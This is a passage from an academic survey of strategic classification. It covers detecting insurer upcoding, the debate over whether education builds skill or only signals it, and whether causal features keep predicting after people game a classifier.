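An applicant usually faces a classifier once, but a health insurer reports diagnoses for thousands of people, so its average behaviour can be studied. In the United States, the government pays insurers more for enrollees with more serious diagnoses, and some insurers report illnesses that their enrollees don't have, which is called upcoding. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang and colleagues look for a way to identify the insurers that upcode most.

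In their model, an insurer whose enrollees have a true diagnosis rate d* reports the rate d that maximises

R(d) − λc(d − d*).

R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how averse the insurer is to gaming. Outsiders don't know d*, so they can't calculate λ. A high reported rate might come from a dishonest insurer or from sick enrollees. The data give only a lower limit for λ, found by assuming that every reported diagnosis is false.

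Ranking insurers by this limit can get the order wrong. In an example from Chang and colleagues, R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration, so each insurer adds 1/(2λ) to its true rate.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 12% |
| λ | 10 | 30 |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower limit for λ | 5 | 3.7 |

Insurer A exaggerates by 5 percentage points and insurer B by only 1.7, but B looks worse because it has the lower limit. The right comparison is between B's report and what A would have reported about B's enrollees, which is 12 + 5 = 17 per cent, more than B's 13.7. Chang and colleagues prove that such comparisons always rank insurers correctly by λ, even though its values remain unknown. They estimate these comparisons from data by treating each insurer as a treatment and comparing reports on people with similar records. This requires that the records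 capture every relevant difference between the insurers' enrollees, and that all insurers face the same payments and cost function c.

They tested the method on simulated data with 20 agents, each making 500 reports. When the agents served very different populations, the best causal method placed 86 per cent of the five worst offenders among its first seven candidates for audit, compared with 52 per cent for a standard outlier-detection method. Ranking agents by their payouts could do worse than a random order, because it did not distinguish agents with sick populations from dishonest ones. When the populations were alike, the causal method lost its advantage.

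Chang and colleagues used real claims from 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Data on private insurers were not widely available, so they treated each state as an agent and compared how often its healthcare providers diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes. They checked the resulting ranking against 104 statistics about healthcare in each state. The strongest positive correlation, 0.294, was with the share of outpatient physical therapy and speech pathology providers that are run for profit (p = 0.036). The ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals came next, at 0.272 (p = 0.053). This fits the suspicion that profit encourages upcoding, but the evidence is weak because, with 104 statistics, we would expect about five to have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

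The method also attributes every remaining difference in diagnosis rates to gaming. If doctors in one state test more carefully for diabetes, the method would not distinguish them from doctors who record diabetes in patients who don't have it. The ranking is also only relative, so even the top-ranked agent might game very little. Chang and colleagues warn that people could use the rankings to make unfounded accusations, and suggest first running the method alongside existing audits without acting on its results.

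## Education as skill and as signal

Some applicants in the certificate example could already program, so the course earned them credit without teaching them anything. Economists have argued for about fifty years over how many students are in the same position. Employers pay more to people with more education, so people have a reason to stay in school whether or not it makes them better at their jobs.

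According to human capital theory, which Gary Becker helped to develop in the early 1960s, education makes people more productive, so the causal diagram has an arrow from schooling to productivity. According to signalling theory, people who are already productive get more schooling because they find it easier, and employers pay them more because schooling is evidence of their ability. In that diagram, ability causes both schooling and productivity, and schooling has no effect on productivity. The causal account would class going to school as improvement under the first theory and as gaming under the second.

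### A school that teaches nothing

The standard signalling model comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, so he pays her what people with the same record have turned out to be worth on average. Her wage is therefore also his prediction of her productivity. Spence divides the record into indices, such as race or age, which she can't choose to change, and signals, such as education, which are "subject to manipulation".

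In his example, some applicants have a productivity of 1 and others a productivity of 2. Getting y units of schooling costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort and boredom as well as money. Schooling has no effect on what they produce. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

| | Less productive | More productive |
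|---|---|---|
| Productivity, with or without schooling | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of 1.5 units of schooling | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Wage minus cost with schooling | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Wage without schooling | 1 | 1 |

The less productive applicants stay out and the more productive ones enrol. When the employer later finds out what his workers can do, everyone he pays 2 is worth 2 and everyone he pays 1 is worth 1, so he has no reason to change the rule. Spence calls the employer's beliefs self-confirming. The same thing happens with any bar between 1 and 2. If the bar were below 1, the less productive would enrol too, and if it were above 2, nobody would enrol.

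The rule works only because schooling costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. In Hardt and colleagues' 2015 game, by contrast, people can face the same costs, and the designer separates them by their original features. Those features already show who deserves acceptance, so adaptation can only make the designer's task harder. Spence's applicants all start with no schooling. The employer knows nothing about any of them until they respond to his rule, so he could not tell the two groups apart if he prevented them from adapting.

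### Gaming that leaves the employer better informed

Suppose the two groups are equally large. An employer who ignored schooling would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and misjudge each person's productivity by 0.5. With the rule, he judges everyone correctly. But nobody has become more productive, so I(f) is zero and the rule incentivizes gaming by Miller and colleagues' definition. Each person who enrols also counts as gaming.

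Deceiving a classifier is therefore different from failing to raise the outcome.

| | Prediction is right afterwards | Prediction is too high afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome rises** | A beginner takes the programming course and learns to program | An hour of test preparation raises the outcome by 1.0 and the prediction by 2.0 |
| **Outcome does not rise** | A productive person in Spence's example goes to school | An unskilled applicant pads her contribution count |

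The definition of "gaming" covers the bottom right cell, the one to its left, and cases such as a borrower who gets a mistake in her credit record corrected. Most people would probably use the word only for the bottom right cell.

Schooling wastes resources in Spence's example. With equal groups, the more productive people end up with 1.25 and the others with 1, but both would get 1.5 if the employer ignored schooling. Raising the schooling requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 would reduce what the more productive people keep from 1.45 to 1.05 without improving the sorting. The more productive people can still gain from signalling if there are few of them. If they make up only a fifth of applicants, the average wage without signalling is 1.2, less than the 1.25 they end up with when they signal.

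Spence accepts the objection that sorting is useful because it gets the right people into the right jobs. To vary his example, suppose that the more productive people produce 2 in a demanding job and the others produce nothing, while everyone produces 1 in a simple job. An employer who can't tell people apart gets an average of 1 per person, however he assigns the jobs. If schooling separates the groups, while still teaching nothing, the average rises to 1.5, and the schooling costs an average of 0.375 per person. The more productive people end up with 1.25 instead of 1, and nobody is worse off.

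Schooling can also persist when it neither teaches nor sorts people. Suppose the groups are again equal in size, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Everyone enrols, because the less productive then end up with 1.1 and the more productive with 1.3. The employer finds that people with schooling are worth 1.5 on average, as he expected, and his belief about people without schooling is never tested because he never meets any. I(f) is zero both here and under the rule that sorts people perfectly, so it can't be used to distinguish an informative requirement from an uninformative one.

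Correct predictions aren't enough to make a rule fair either. In another of Spence's examples, the employer requires 1.1 units of schooling from men and 1.9 from women, although both sexes have the same abilities and costs. Both requirements are self-confirming, so the employer predicts everyone's productivity correctly. But after the cost of schooling, a productive woman keeps 1.05 and an equally productive man keeps 1.45.

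### The same wages under either theory

Suppose instead that everyone produces 1 without schooling, and that 1.5 units of schooling would raise anyone's productivity to 2. If the costs are the same as before, the same people enrol, and the employer pays the same wages and again predicts everyone's productivity correctly. But schooling has raised the productivity of half the applicants by 1, so I(f) is 0.5 instead of zero. An economist with complete records of schooling, wages and output couldn't tell this case from Spence's.

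*Quantifying the Signaling Role of Education* (Kaymak, 2025) shows that the problem is more general. In Kaymak's model, schooling both teaches and signals, and employers correctly infer ability from it. Given the schooling people chose, wages then depend on schooling and ability in the same way no matter how important signalling is. To separate the theories, researchers need something that changes people's schooling, or what employers infer from it, for reasons unrelated to ability.

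### Diplomas at the pass mark

Some American states require students to pass an exit exam to get a high school diploma. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared the later earnings of students who barely passed and students who barely failed. The two groups should be nearly identical except for the diploma, which can't by itself make anyone more productive. The comparison is therefore close to an intervention on a proxy feature. If employers treat the diploma as a signal, those who barely passed should earn more.

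Clark and Martorell found little evidence that a diploma itself raises earnings. An earlier version of their paper (Martorell and Clark 2010), which used data from Florida and Texas, ruled out an effect larger than 5 or 6 per cent. An effect just below that limit would still matter to a worker, but it would be smaller than the ordinary earnings gap between people with and without diplomas.

Clark and Martorell presented their design as a way to distinguish human capital from signalling. Graetz (2017), in *Human Capital, Signaling, and Employer Learning*, argues that no such design can do this. In Graetz's model, students choose how much to study, and their exam score is their knowledge plus luck. Talented students find studying easier, so they know more. Productivity is

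a × knowledge + b × talent,

which gives a pure human capital theory if b is zero and a pure signalling theory if a is zero. In either case, people with diplomas are more productive on average than people without them, so employers who can't see the scores pay more for a diploma.

Suppose diploma holders have an average productivity of 2 and everyone else has an average of 1. Two students with a productivity of 1.5 take the exam, and one just passes while the other just fails. Employers pay the first student 2 and the second 1. This difference is the same whether diploma holders are more productive because of what they learned or because of the talent they started with. Graetz calls it the diploma's information value. An earlier version of another paper on British degree classes, by Graetz and a co-author, had treated such a difference as evidence for signalling.

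Finding little effect suggests that this diploma gave employers little information that was new to them and that they cared about. It doesn't show that schooling in general is a poor signal, because students on either side of the pass mark had usually spent about as long at school, and employers could see that too.

The comparison does show when employers are mistaken, because they overpay one of the two students and underpay the other. The pay gap should close as employers learn what each student can do. Graetz cites research on American graduates by Khoo and Ost, in which honours raised wages for two years after graduation but not in the third.

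Other evidence counts against both theories in their pure forms. Graetz describes a Swedish study that compared young men who took cognitive tests for military service on different dates. Ten more days of school raised their scores by 1 per cent of a standard deviation, while extra days outside school had almost no effect. If school taught nothing, the two kinds of day should have had the same effect.

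Bedard's research on access to American universities, which Graetz also discusses, provides evidence against pure human capital theory. When a university becomes easier to enter, some able people who would have stopped after high school go on to a degree. Employers then think less of people with only a high school diploma, so a diploma is worth less to weaker students and more of them drop out. Human capital theory doesn't predict this, and Bedard found suggestive evidence that it happens.

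### Compulsory schooling in Norway

Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven to nine years between 1960 and 1975, at different times in different municipalities. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, use this reform to separate the effect of schooling on productivity from its effect on employers' beliefs. Their method depends on whether employers knew that the law had kept someone in school.

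In each of the two invented worlds, a town has equal numbers of people who would and wouldn't have enrolled, so the average wage is 1.5. A new law then makes everyone get 1.5 units of schooling.

| | Average wage if employers don't know about the law | Average wage if employers know |
|---|---|---|
| School only reveals productivity | 2 | 1.5 |
| School only raises productivity | 2 | 2 |

Employers who don't know about the law assume everyone in the town is the kind of person who chooses school, and they pay accordingly. The wages they pay show the private return, the effect of schooling on earnings. Employers who know about the law pay only for what school has added. The wages they pay show what Aryal and colleagues call the social return, the effect of schooling on productivity. The difference between the two returns is the value of the signal.

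Norway had 732 municipalities in 160 local labour markets. Aryal and colleagues assume that employers knew when the reform had reached the largest municipality in their market, but not when it had reached the smaller ones, which averaged 3,500 inhabitants. They followed the earnings of men born between 1950 and 1980. For men from the smaller municipalities, the return to a year of schooling started high, fell quickly, and settled at about 5.5 per cent after 15 years of work. For men from the largest municipality in each market, it averaged 8.8 per cent and showed no systematic trend.

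If the effect of schooling on productivity stays the same throughout a career, the private return after t years of work is

β + θ_t φ.

β is the effect of a year of schooling on productivity, and φ is the extra ability that employers infer from that year. θ_t is the weight they still give to this inference. It starts at 1 and falls towards zero as they see more of a person's work:

θ_t = (1 − κ) / (1 + (t − 1)κ),

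where κ measures how fast they learn. Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, report the values that best fit the smaller municipalities. The return starts at 19.5 per cent and falls towards 5.5, with κ at 0.55. By this formula it is down to 11.8 per cent after one year and 7.5 per cent after five.

Aryal and colleagues estimate that the private return to a year of schooling is 7.9 per cent over a whole career. They attribute 70 per cent of this return (about 5.5 percentage points) to productivity and 30 per cent (about 2.4 points) to signalling. Since wages are employers' predictions, the 70 per cent corresponds to the outcome gain as a share of the predicted gain. That share was 50 per cent for the hour of test preparation.

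The social return in the largest municipalities, 8.8 per cent, is higher than the full private return of 7.9 per cent. If both figures described the same people, signalling would have a negative value. Aryal and colleagues avoid this by allowing schooling to be more productive in one group than in the other. They assume only that its effect changes with experience in the same way in both. The 70 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on how returns in the smaller municipalities fell over time, and much less on a direct comparison of informed and uninformed employers.

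The estimate also assumes that competition makes wages equal to expected productivity, and that employers eventually learn everything relevant about a worker. Some employers may have known about the reform in the smaller municipalities as well. Aryal and colleagues show that such partial knowledge would make their figure for signalling too low.

### Whether anyone can measure the shares

Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, argues that evidence can rule out the two pure theories but can do little more. Splitting the return to education into human capital and signalling shares is a mediation problem, like splitting the effect of test preparation. One path from schooling to earnings runs through ability and another through employers' beliefs. To measure either share, researchers would have to identify and measure every variable on one of the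 paths.

Neither path has such a list. "Ability" in these theories means anything that makes a person a better worker, including habits such as handing in work on time. If tests show that students learned little, a defender of human capital theory can reply that they learned something the tests didn't cover. Defenders of signalling can explain why employers have found no cheaper way than education to identify good workers by saying that it reveals traits like conscientiousness, which are hard to test. Researchers rarely have data on employers' beliefs.

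Many variables also belong on both paths. Huntington-Klein discusses Arteaga's research on a leading economics and business programme in Colombia that cut its required coursework. Its graduates later earned less, apparently because they had learned less. But the region's top employers gave applicants written exams that covered some of the dropped material, so graduates may have earned less because they were worse at the job or because they did worse in the exams. To tell which, we would need to know whether the material was useful at work.

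The extra pay for finishing a degree is another example. The final year of a degree raises wages much more than any earlier year, and many economists regard this as a signalling effect, since students presumably don't learn far more in that year. Huntington-Klein simulated a four-year course whose students all start with the same ability. Each year every student learns a random amount, and the university fails the tenth who have learned least. Employers pay each group its average ability. The second year raised wages by 28 per cent, the third by 31 per cent and the fourth by 115 per cent. All the differences in ability came from learning at university, so the jump in the final year can't have come from revealing abilities that students already had.

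Much of this argument doesn't apply to the Norwegian study. Aryal and colleagues don't need to measure ability or beliefs, because the reform they use changes schooling, and employers know about it, which largely prevents them from drawing the wrong conclusion from the change. The reform resembles the tutoring company's experiment with separate courses in subject and technique. Huntington-Klein accepts that researchers sometimes find such circumstances, so "unresolvable" seems too strong when applied to a particular reform.

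However, two of Huntington-Klein's objections still apply. The first is that people who get a good job early on because an employer overestimated them may learn things there that they wouldn't have learned elsewhere, and so still earn more after 15 years. Aryal and colleagues would count that lasting gain as an effect of schooling on productivity, although it began with a signal. Like partial knowledge of the reform, this would make their estimate of 30 per cent for signalling too low.

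The other objection is that the shares vary too much to generalize from one estimate. The Norwegian result describes men whom the law kept at school for up to two more years, and the split could be quite different for a university degree. Huntington-Klein cites evidence that teachers with a master's degree in education are no more effective than other teachers, although many pay agreements guarantee them higher salaries. The shares may also change over time, because a signal is worth more to a worker if employers take longer to learn the worker's actual ability. Using scores on a cognitive test, Ablay and Lange estimate that employers' initial errors about Americans born between 1957 and 1964 halved in about three years, compared with about eight years for those born between 1980 and 1984.

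Huntington-Klein would rather have economists measure how education affects the person who gets it and how it affects everyone else. These measurements would be more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise universities, because signalling can benefit others by improving the match between people and jobs. But we couldn't use them to tell whether a student has improved or gamed, since both can raise her earnings.

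### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Economists have continued to estimate the shares, with very different results.

Kaymak compares occupations. Workers have less reason to signal where employers quickly see how good they are, so people of a given ability should get less schooling in those occupations. A similar pattern could arise if schooling is more useful in some occupations than in others. Kaymak separates the two explanations by looking at which workers enter which occupations. In the model, abler workers are drawn to jobs where skills from school matter more, and less able workers to jobs where signalling matters more, because the abler workers are the ones who need extra schooling to stand out. Kaymak concludes that signalling accounts for 23 per cent of the return to education, and that employers' inability to see ability directly costs the average worker the equivalent of 7.6 per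 cent of lifetime earnings.

Kejriwal, Li and Totty (2025), in *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They use a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979, and infer people's unmeasured abilities from patterns in their earnings over time. They attribute 47 per cent of the apparent return to schooling to more able people getting more schooling, 39 per cent to signalling and 14 per cent to human capital. Almost all the signalling comes from college degrees and very little from high school diplomas, which fits what Clark and Martorell found.

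| | Human capital | Signalling | What counts as signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aryal and colleagues | 70% | 30% | The part of the return that disappears as employers learn |
| Kaymak | 77% | 23% | The part that explains schooling choices across occupations |
| Kejriwal and colleagues | 26% | 74% | The extra pay for completing a degree |

The last row leaves out the 47 per cent due to ability, to make it comparable with the others. Its high figure for signalling depends on treating all the extra pay for completing a degree as a signal, but Huntington-Klein's simulation shows that this extra pay can also come from learning. The figures from Kaymak and from Aryal and colleagues don't have this problem, but they rely more on economic models of what employers know and how they set wages. The Norwegian estimate seems the most informative of the three because a real reform changed how long people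 stayed at school, though it applies only to two years of compulsory schooling.

*Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), on the expansion of colleges in India, shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. Graduates earned more than other workers on average, but this advantage shrank where colleges expanded most. The study treats the average advantage as human capital and the shrinkage as a loss of signalling value. Employers might think less of degrees because weaker students now get them or because the colleges have got worse, and wages alone can't distinguish these causes. A partial check suggested that the colleges had got worse, or that both causes were at work. But if the colleges have got worse, recent graduates may also have learned less, so some of the apparent loss of signalling value may be a loss of skill.

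## Whether causal features still predict after people respond

In the parts of India where colleges expanded most, a degree became a weaker predictor of higher earnings. Any feature that a classifier rewards can become less predictive in the same way once people start to increase it. A common recommendation is to use only features that cause the true outcome. For example, if practice makes people skilled, someone who practises more because of the classifier should end up about as skilled as people who already practised that much.

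### Invariance

The idea behind this advice is that the relation between an outcome and its causes stays the same when the causes change. Statisticians call this invariance. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, write the outcome in an environment e as

Y^e = g(X^e, ε^e),

where X^e stands for all the direct causes of Y. An environment is any setting that data come from, such as a country, a year, or a population that has just learned how a bank grants loans. The causes can have a different distribution in each environment. The function g and the distribution of the noise ε^e must stay the same, and the noise must be independent of the causes. People with the same values of the causes then have the same chances of each outcome everywhere.

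Peters and colleagues look for causes by finding sets of features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. Designers who expect strategic responses reason in the opposite direction, starting from the causes and expecting their relation to the outcome to stay the same when people change them.

Causal features still predict after people respond only under certain conditions. No intervention may act on the outcome directly. A bank that also gave applicants free budgeting advice, for example, would change how the features relate to the outcome. The features must also include every direct cause, and indirect causes may not be enough. If contributions improve skill only through maintainers' comments, they stop improving it once maintainers stop commenting, and a rule based on contributions stops working. Rewarding a feature can therefore encourage improvement even if the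 feature is not a stable predictor.

People's responses also mustn't depend on hidden causes of the outcome. In Spence's example they do, because productive people find schooling easier. Even if schooling taught people something, those who responded to a new requirement would differ from those who didn't in ways employers couldn't see.

### Two kinds of shift

*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) works out how people's responses change the data. In its model, observed causes x_c and unobserved causes u together determine the outcome, y = h(x_c, u). The designer also sees proxies, which correlate with u but don't affect y. Let p(x) be the share of people with features x, and p(y | x) the share of those people who have outcome y.

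In an invented example, 300 applicants each have a low, medium or high level of a single feature. The company accepts only those at the high level. Applicants at the medium level can reach the high level, but those at the low level can't.

| Level | People before | Skilled before | People after | Skilled after, if the feature is a proxy | Skilled after, if it is a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
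| Low | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 100 | 50% | 0 | – | – |
| High | 100 | 90% | 200 | 70% | 90% |

If the feature is a proxy, such as a contribution count that people can pad, those who move are no more skilled than before. The high level now contains 90 skilled people who were already there and 50 who have just arrived, which is 70 per cent of 200. In general,

p_f(y | x′) = Σ p(y | x) × p(x) / p_f(x′),

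where the sum runs over every starting point x from which people move to x′, and the subscript f marks shares after the response. Both p(x) and p(y | x) have changed.

Now suppose that the feature is a cause, such as practice, and that it is independent of the unobserved causes. Before anyone responds,

p(y | x_c) = Σ p(u), summed over every u for which h(x_c, u) = y.

The formula contains p(u), the share of the whole population with hidden causes u, because independence means that every level has the same mix of hidden causes. People decide whether to move based only on x_c, so the newcomers at the high level have that mix too. The response therefore does not change the sum, and 90 per cent of people at the high level are still skilled. Only p(x) has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift.

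The company now makes 30 mistakes if it uses the cause and 70 if it uses the proxy. However, it can predict the 70 per cent error rate and take it into account before it publishes a rule, because that rate depends only on the original data and on who will move.

Covariate shift can be harder to prepare for, because people may move to levels where the designer has little data. To test this, Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated people's responses using the spam data from Hardt and colleagues, and made one causal feature helpful within the range of the original data but harmful beyond it. A method that allowed for gaming, but not for changes in the outcome, moved 7.2 per cent of users from a good outcome to a bad one. Its estimated accuracy was 91 per cent, but its actual accuracy was 84 per cent. A method that estimated the effect of the features on the outcome, and updated the estimate as people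 responded, was 92 per cent accurate.

### A hidden common cause

Causal features may not predict as well after people respond if they correlate with a hidden factor that also affects the outcome. Suppose that people become skilled only if they are talented and practise a lot, and that talented people enjoy practising more. Of 100 people who practise a lot, 80 are talented, and of 100 who practise little, 20 are. At first, 80 per cent of those who practise a lot are skilled. If a rule then gets everyone to practise a lot, 100 of the 200 are skilled, or 50 per cent. The extra practice has made 20 more people skilled, but a company that still expected 80 per cent would overestimate the share by 30 percentage points. If practice had been only a proxy, with no effect on skill, the share would have fallen to 40 per cent, which is not much worse.

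For the general case, Horowitz and Rosenfeld define a quantity ν, which compares how common a hidden cause is among the people who end up at x′ with how common it is in the whole population. They say that covariate shift approximately holds when ν is close to 1, but this isn't quite right when features and hidden causes correlate from the start. In the practice example, ν for talent among people who practise a lot falls from 1.6 to exactly 1, while the share of them who are skilled falls by 30 percentage points. Checking whether ν has changed would be a better test.

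### Leaving the ambiguous region

Góis and colleagues study a diagram in which a hidden variable U affects both the outcome and the proxies, but not the causal features. Sometimes U matters only for some people. Suppose borrowers who earn at least 30 thousand always repay and those who earn less than 20 thousand never do. Borrowers in between repay only if their families would add 10 thousand to their income, and the bank can't see whether they would. Góis and colleagues call this middle range the ambiguous region.

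Take 200 borrowers with incomes spread evenly between 20 and 40, and suppose that half of them at every income have families that would help. If the bank sets its bar at an income of 30, the number of mistakes depends on how much people can raise their incomes:

- if they can't, the bank wrongly rejects 50 people who would have repaid
- if they can add up to 5, it wrongly rejects 25
- if they can add up to 10, everyone reaches the bar and repays, so it makes no mistakes

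Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this. If everyone in the ambiguous region can change their features enough to leave it, some classifier that uses only causal features makes no mistakes after people respond, even if they are willing to make bigger changes than the designer expected. The proof assumes that the causal features and U fully determine the outcome, and that moving each causal feature in a certain direction never makes the outcome worse.

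Borrowers bear the burden of this accuracy. Fifty of the hundred people between 20 and 30 become able to repay, but the other fifty could have repaid anyway and have to raise their incomes just to prove it.

Góis and colleagues also ran simulations with one causal feature and one proxy. The more people could adapt, the less weight the best classifier gave to the proxy, until it gave none. When people adapted more than the designer had planned for, the causal classifier stayed accurate while the one that used the proxy got worse. But the simulated data came from the same diagram as the theorem, so the simulations don't test whether real borrowers fit that diagram.

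### How bad the errors can get

If chance also affects the outcome, no classifier can be perfect. Góis and colleagues then measure errors by cross-entropy, which charges a classifier −log₂ of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50 per cent always costs 1 bit, while a forecast of 99 per cent costs almost nothing if it comes true and 6.6 bits if it doesn't. They split the average loss after adaptation into three parts:

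- incomplete information error, from not seeing U
- transfer error, from having learned a relation that no longer holds
- the randomness that would remain even if the designer could see U

The best causal classifier has no transfer error, because the relation it learned still holds after people respond. Its loss is at most H(U) + H(Y|X), where H measures uncertainty in bits. The transfer error of a classifier that uses proxies has no upper limit. Suppose a bank lends to people whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 99 per cent, people game their way to exactly that prediction, and only half of them repay. The average loss on these people is 3.3 bits. Raising the cutoff to 99.99 per cent raises this loss to 6.6 bits.

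The difference between a bounded and an unbounded loss is smaller than it sounds. In both versions of the example half the loans go bad, and the loss doubles only because the classifier was more confident. The bound for causal classifiers is also quite loose. If half of all borrowers have families that would help, H(U) alone is 1 bit, which is the loss from giving every borrower a 50 per cent chance of repaying. Adding the three parts exactly shows that a causal classifier can't do worse than 1 bit on a yes-or-no outcome, which guarantees only that it does no worse than a bank that knows nothing.

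The guarantee also requires the causal features to be independent of U. In Góis and colleagues' loan example, this means that family background does not affect income, which is hard to believe. If it does affect income, the relation between income and repayment can shift in the same way as the relation between practice and skill.

### When applicants gain as well

A bank that anticipates people's responses tends to raise its bar, which is bad for applicants who care only about acceptance. Góis and colleagues show that applicants can still gain overall if being accepted and then failing is costly enough, as when a borrower defaults and loses her home. Let δ be the value of acceptance and δ₂ the later cost of failing. When the bank starts to anticipate responses, applicants gain on average if

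δ₂ > (C + δ(L + R)) / (M + R).

C is the extra cost of adapting, averaged over everyone. L is the share of people the bank used to accept rightly and now rejects. R is the share it used to accept wrongly and now rightly rejects, and M is the share who switch from gaming to improving. With δ = 1, C = 0.02, L = R = 5 per cent and M = 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8. Applicants therefore gain if the harm from failing is greater than 0.8, even if it is less than the value of acceptance. But people in this model ignore δ₂ when they decide how to respond, so they may not see the higher bar as a benefit when they make that decision.

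Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee improvement either. In an example adapted from Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 100 unskilled applicants could all reach a bar by practising, but only 50 of them would become skilled. If the company sets that bar, 50 applicants improve and the company wrongly accepts the other 50. If it sets a bar that none of the 100 can reach, it correctly rejects them all, but nobody improves.

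### What the proxies were worth

A designer who drops proxies loses whatever they reveal about hidden causes. Suppose that, before the bank announces anything, a borrower has a diploma if and only if her family would help her. A bank that adds 10 to the income of anyone with a diploma then predicts repayment perfectly, while a bank that looks only at income makes 50 mistakes. After the announcement, which bank predicts better depends on what people can change. Suppose getting a diploma takes as much effort as raising one's income by 2, and nobody will spend more effort than raising their income by 10 would take.

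| What borrowers can change | Mistakes using income alone | Mistakes using income and diplomas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Only diplomas | 50 | 50 |
| Income and diplomas | 0 | 40 |

Dropping diplomas helps only in the last row, where 40 borrowers who could have raised their incomes buy diplomas instead. In the middle row, gaming makes diplomas useless, but the bank is no worse off than if it had never used them.

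Horowitz and Rosenfeld's experiments also suggest that discarding features reduces accuracy. Over ten rounds of retraining, a method that used only causal features improved much less than their own method, which used both causal and proxy features. Their method's accuracy fell slowly when they deliberately mislabeled some causal features as proxies and vice versa, but quickly when they removed the same features.

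### Sixteen real prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran the largest test of causal features on real data, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as regions or groups of people, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

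For each task they picked out the features that almost certainly affect the outcome, and a larger set that arguably do. In the diabetes task, four of the 25 features, including sex and former smoking, counted as causal. Seventeen counted as arguably causal. This larger set included diet, which affects the risk of diabetes but which people also change after a diagnosis. The main results were:

- Models that used all the features were the most accurate in both old and new domains in all 16 tasks, allowing for margins of error.
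- In seven tasks, models that used only causal features did little more than predict the commoner outcome for everyone.
- In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between old and new domains with all the features than with causal features alone.
- In the five tasks where the data included effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, adding them to the causal features made predictions in the new domain more accurate.

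Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for these results and another 468,000 to check them. They also tried algorithms designed to find invariant relations, which did no better than standard models using the arguably causal features. Random subsets of features almost never beat the full set. The exception was a task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study, improved predictions in the new domain.

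Peters and colleagues promise invariance only for a complete set of direct causes, so the strict causal sets are not a fair test of it. In two of the hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt kept five of 7,491 features. The arguably causal sets are a better test, and they showed no sign of being more stable. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the fall in accuracy with these sets was statistically indistinguishable from the fall with all the features. Nastl and Hardt don't think this contradicts the theory, and conclude that data like these rarely meet its assumptions.

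In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute these results to hidden common causes that differ between domains. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data predicts that it falls. The model does better with an extra feature that doesn't cause the outcome but carries information about the hidden cause. On this explanation, non-causal features help because they are proxies for unrecorded causes.

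Slides for a later version, *When Shifts Happen*, report accuracy for five training methods using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. With boosted decision trees, accuracy in new domains was 69.9 per cent with causal features, 76.7 with arguably causal ones and 77.0 with all features. For three of the other four methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set. Most of the benefit may therefore come from including enough causes rather than from adding features that aren't causes.

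### Why responses to a rule may be different

These studies compare populations that differ for reasons other than gaming. When a bank expands into another state, the people there haven't bought diplomas to get its loans, so a diploma can still indicate that an applicant has a helpful family. Gaming destroys the information that makes a proxy like this useful.

Nastl and Hardt suggest why using all the features works so well across ordinary domains. If the domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best predictor in one is also the best in the others. Gaming doesn't meet this condition, because it gives the same features to people with different chances of a good outcome. In the example with 300 applicants, gaming lowered the share of skilled people at the high level from 90 to 70 per cent.

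In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features gave the best predictions in a new domain only when the shift between domains was strong. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) argues that a dataset tests causal methods properly only if misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. Gaming is more likely to cause such a shift than using the classifier in another state is, because people who game a classifier change the features it rewards.

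Nastl and Hardt used data on real people who weren't responding to the classifiers being tested. That is a good reason not to apply their result directly to strategic classification, but it isn't evidence that causal features do better there. The experiments that favour causal features, by Horowitz and Rosenfeld and by Góis and colleagues, simulate how people respond.

A designer may be able to use some proxies and drop others. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in a population with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the new population, but if the other doesn't, a model can use it alongside the causes and still be invariant. By the same reasoning, a bank could keep a proxy that borrowers can't fake.

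If the designer isn't sure which proxies people will fake, outcomes observed after people respond can help. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with a large old dataset and a small new one. They show that causal knowledge helps if the candidate models differ enough in how well they predict the new data. The number of new observations needed to pick the best model is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in the models' average squared errors. Halving Δ doubles the number needed, but may quadruple it for ordinary cross-validation. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so a bank should find it easier to spot a proxy that many people are faking than one that only a few are. But a bank normally sees repayments only from the people it lends to, so it would have to make some loans that its current rule would refuse.

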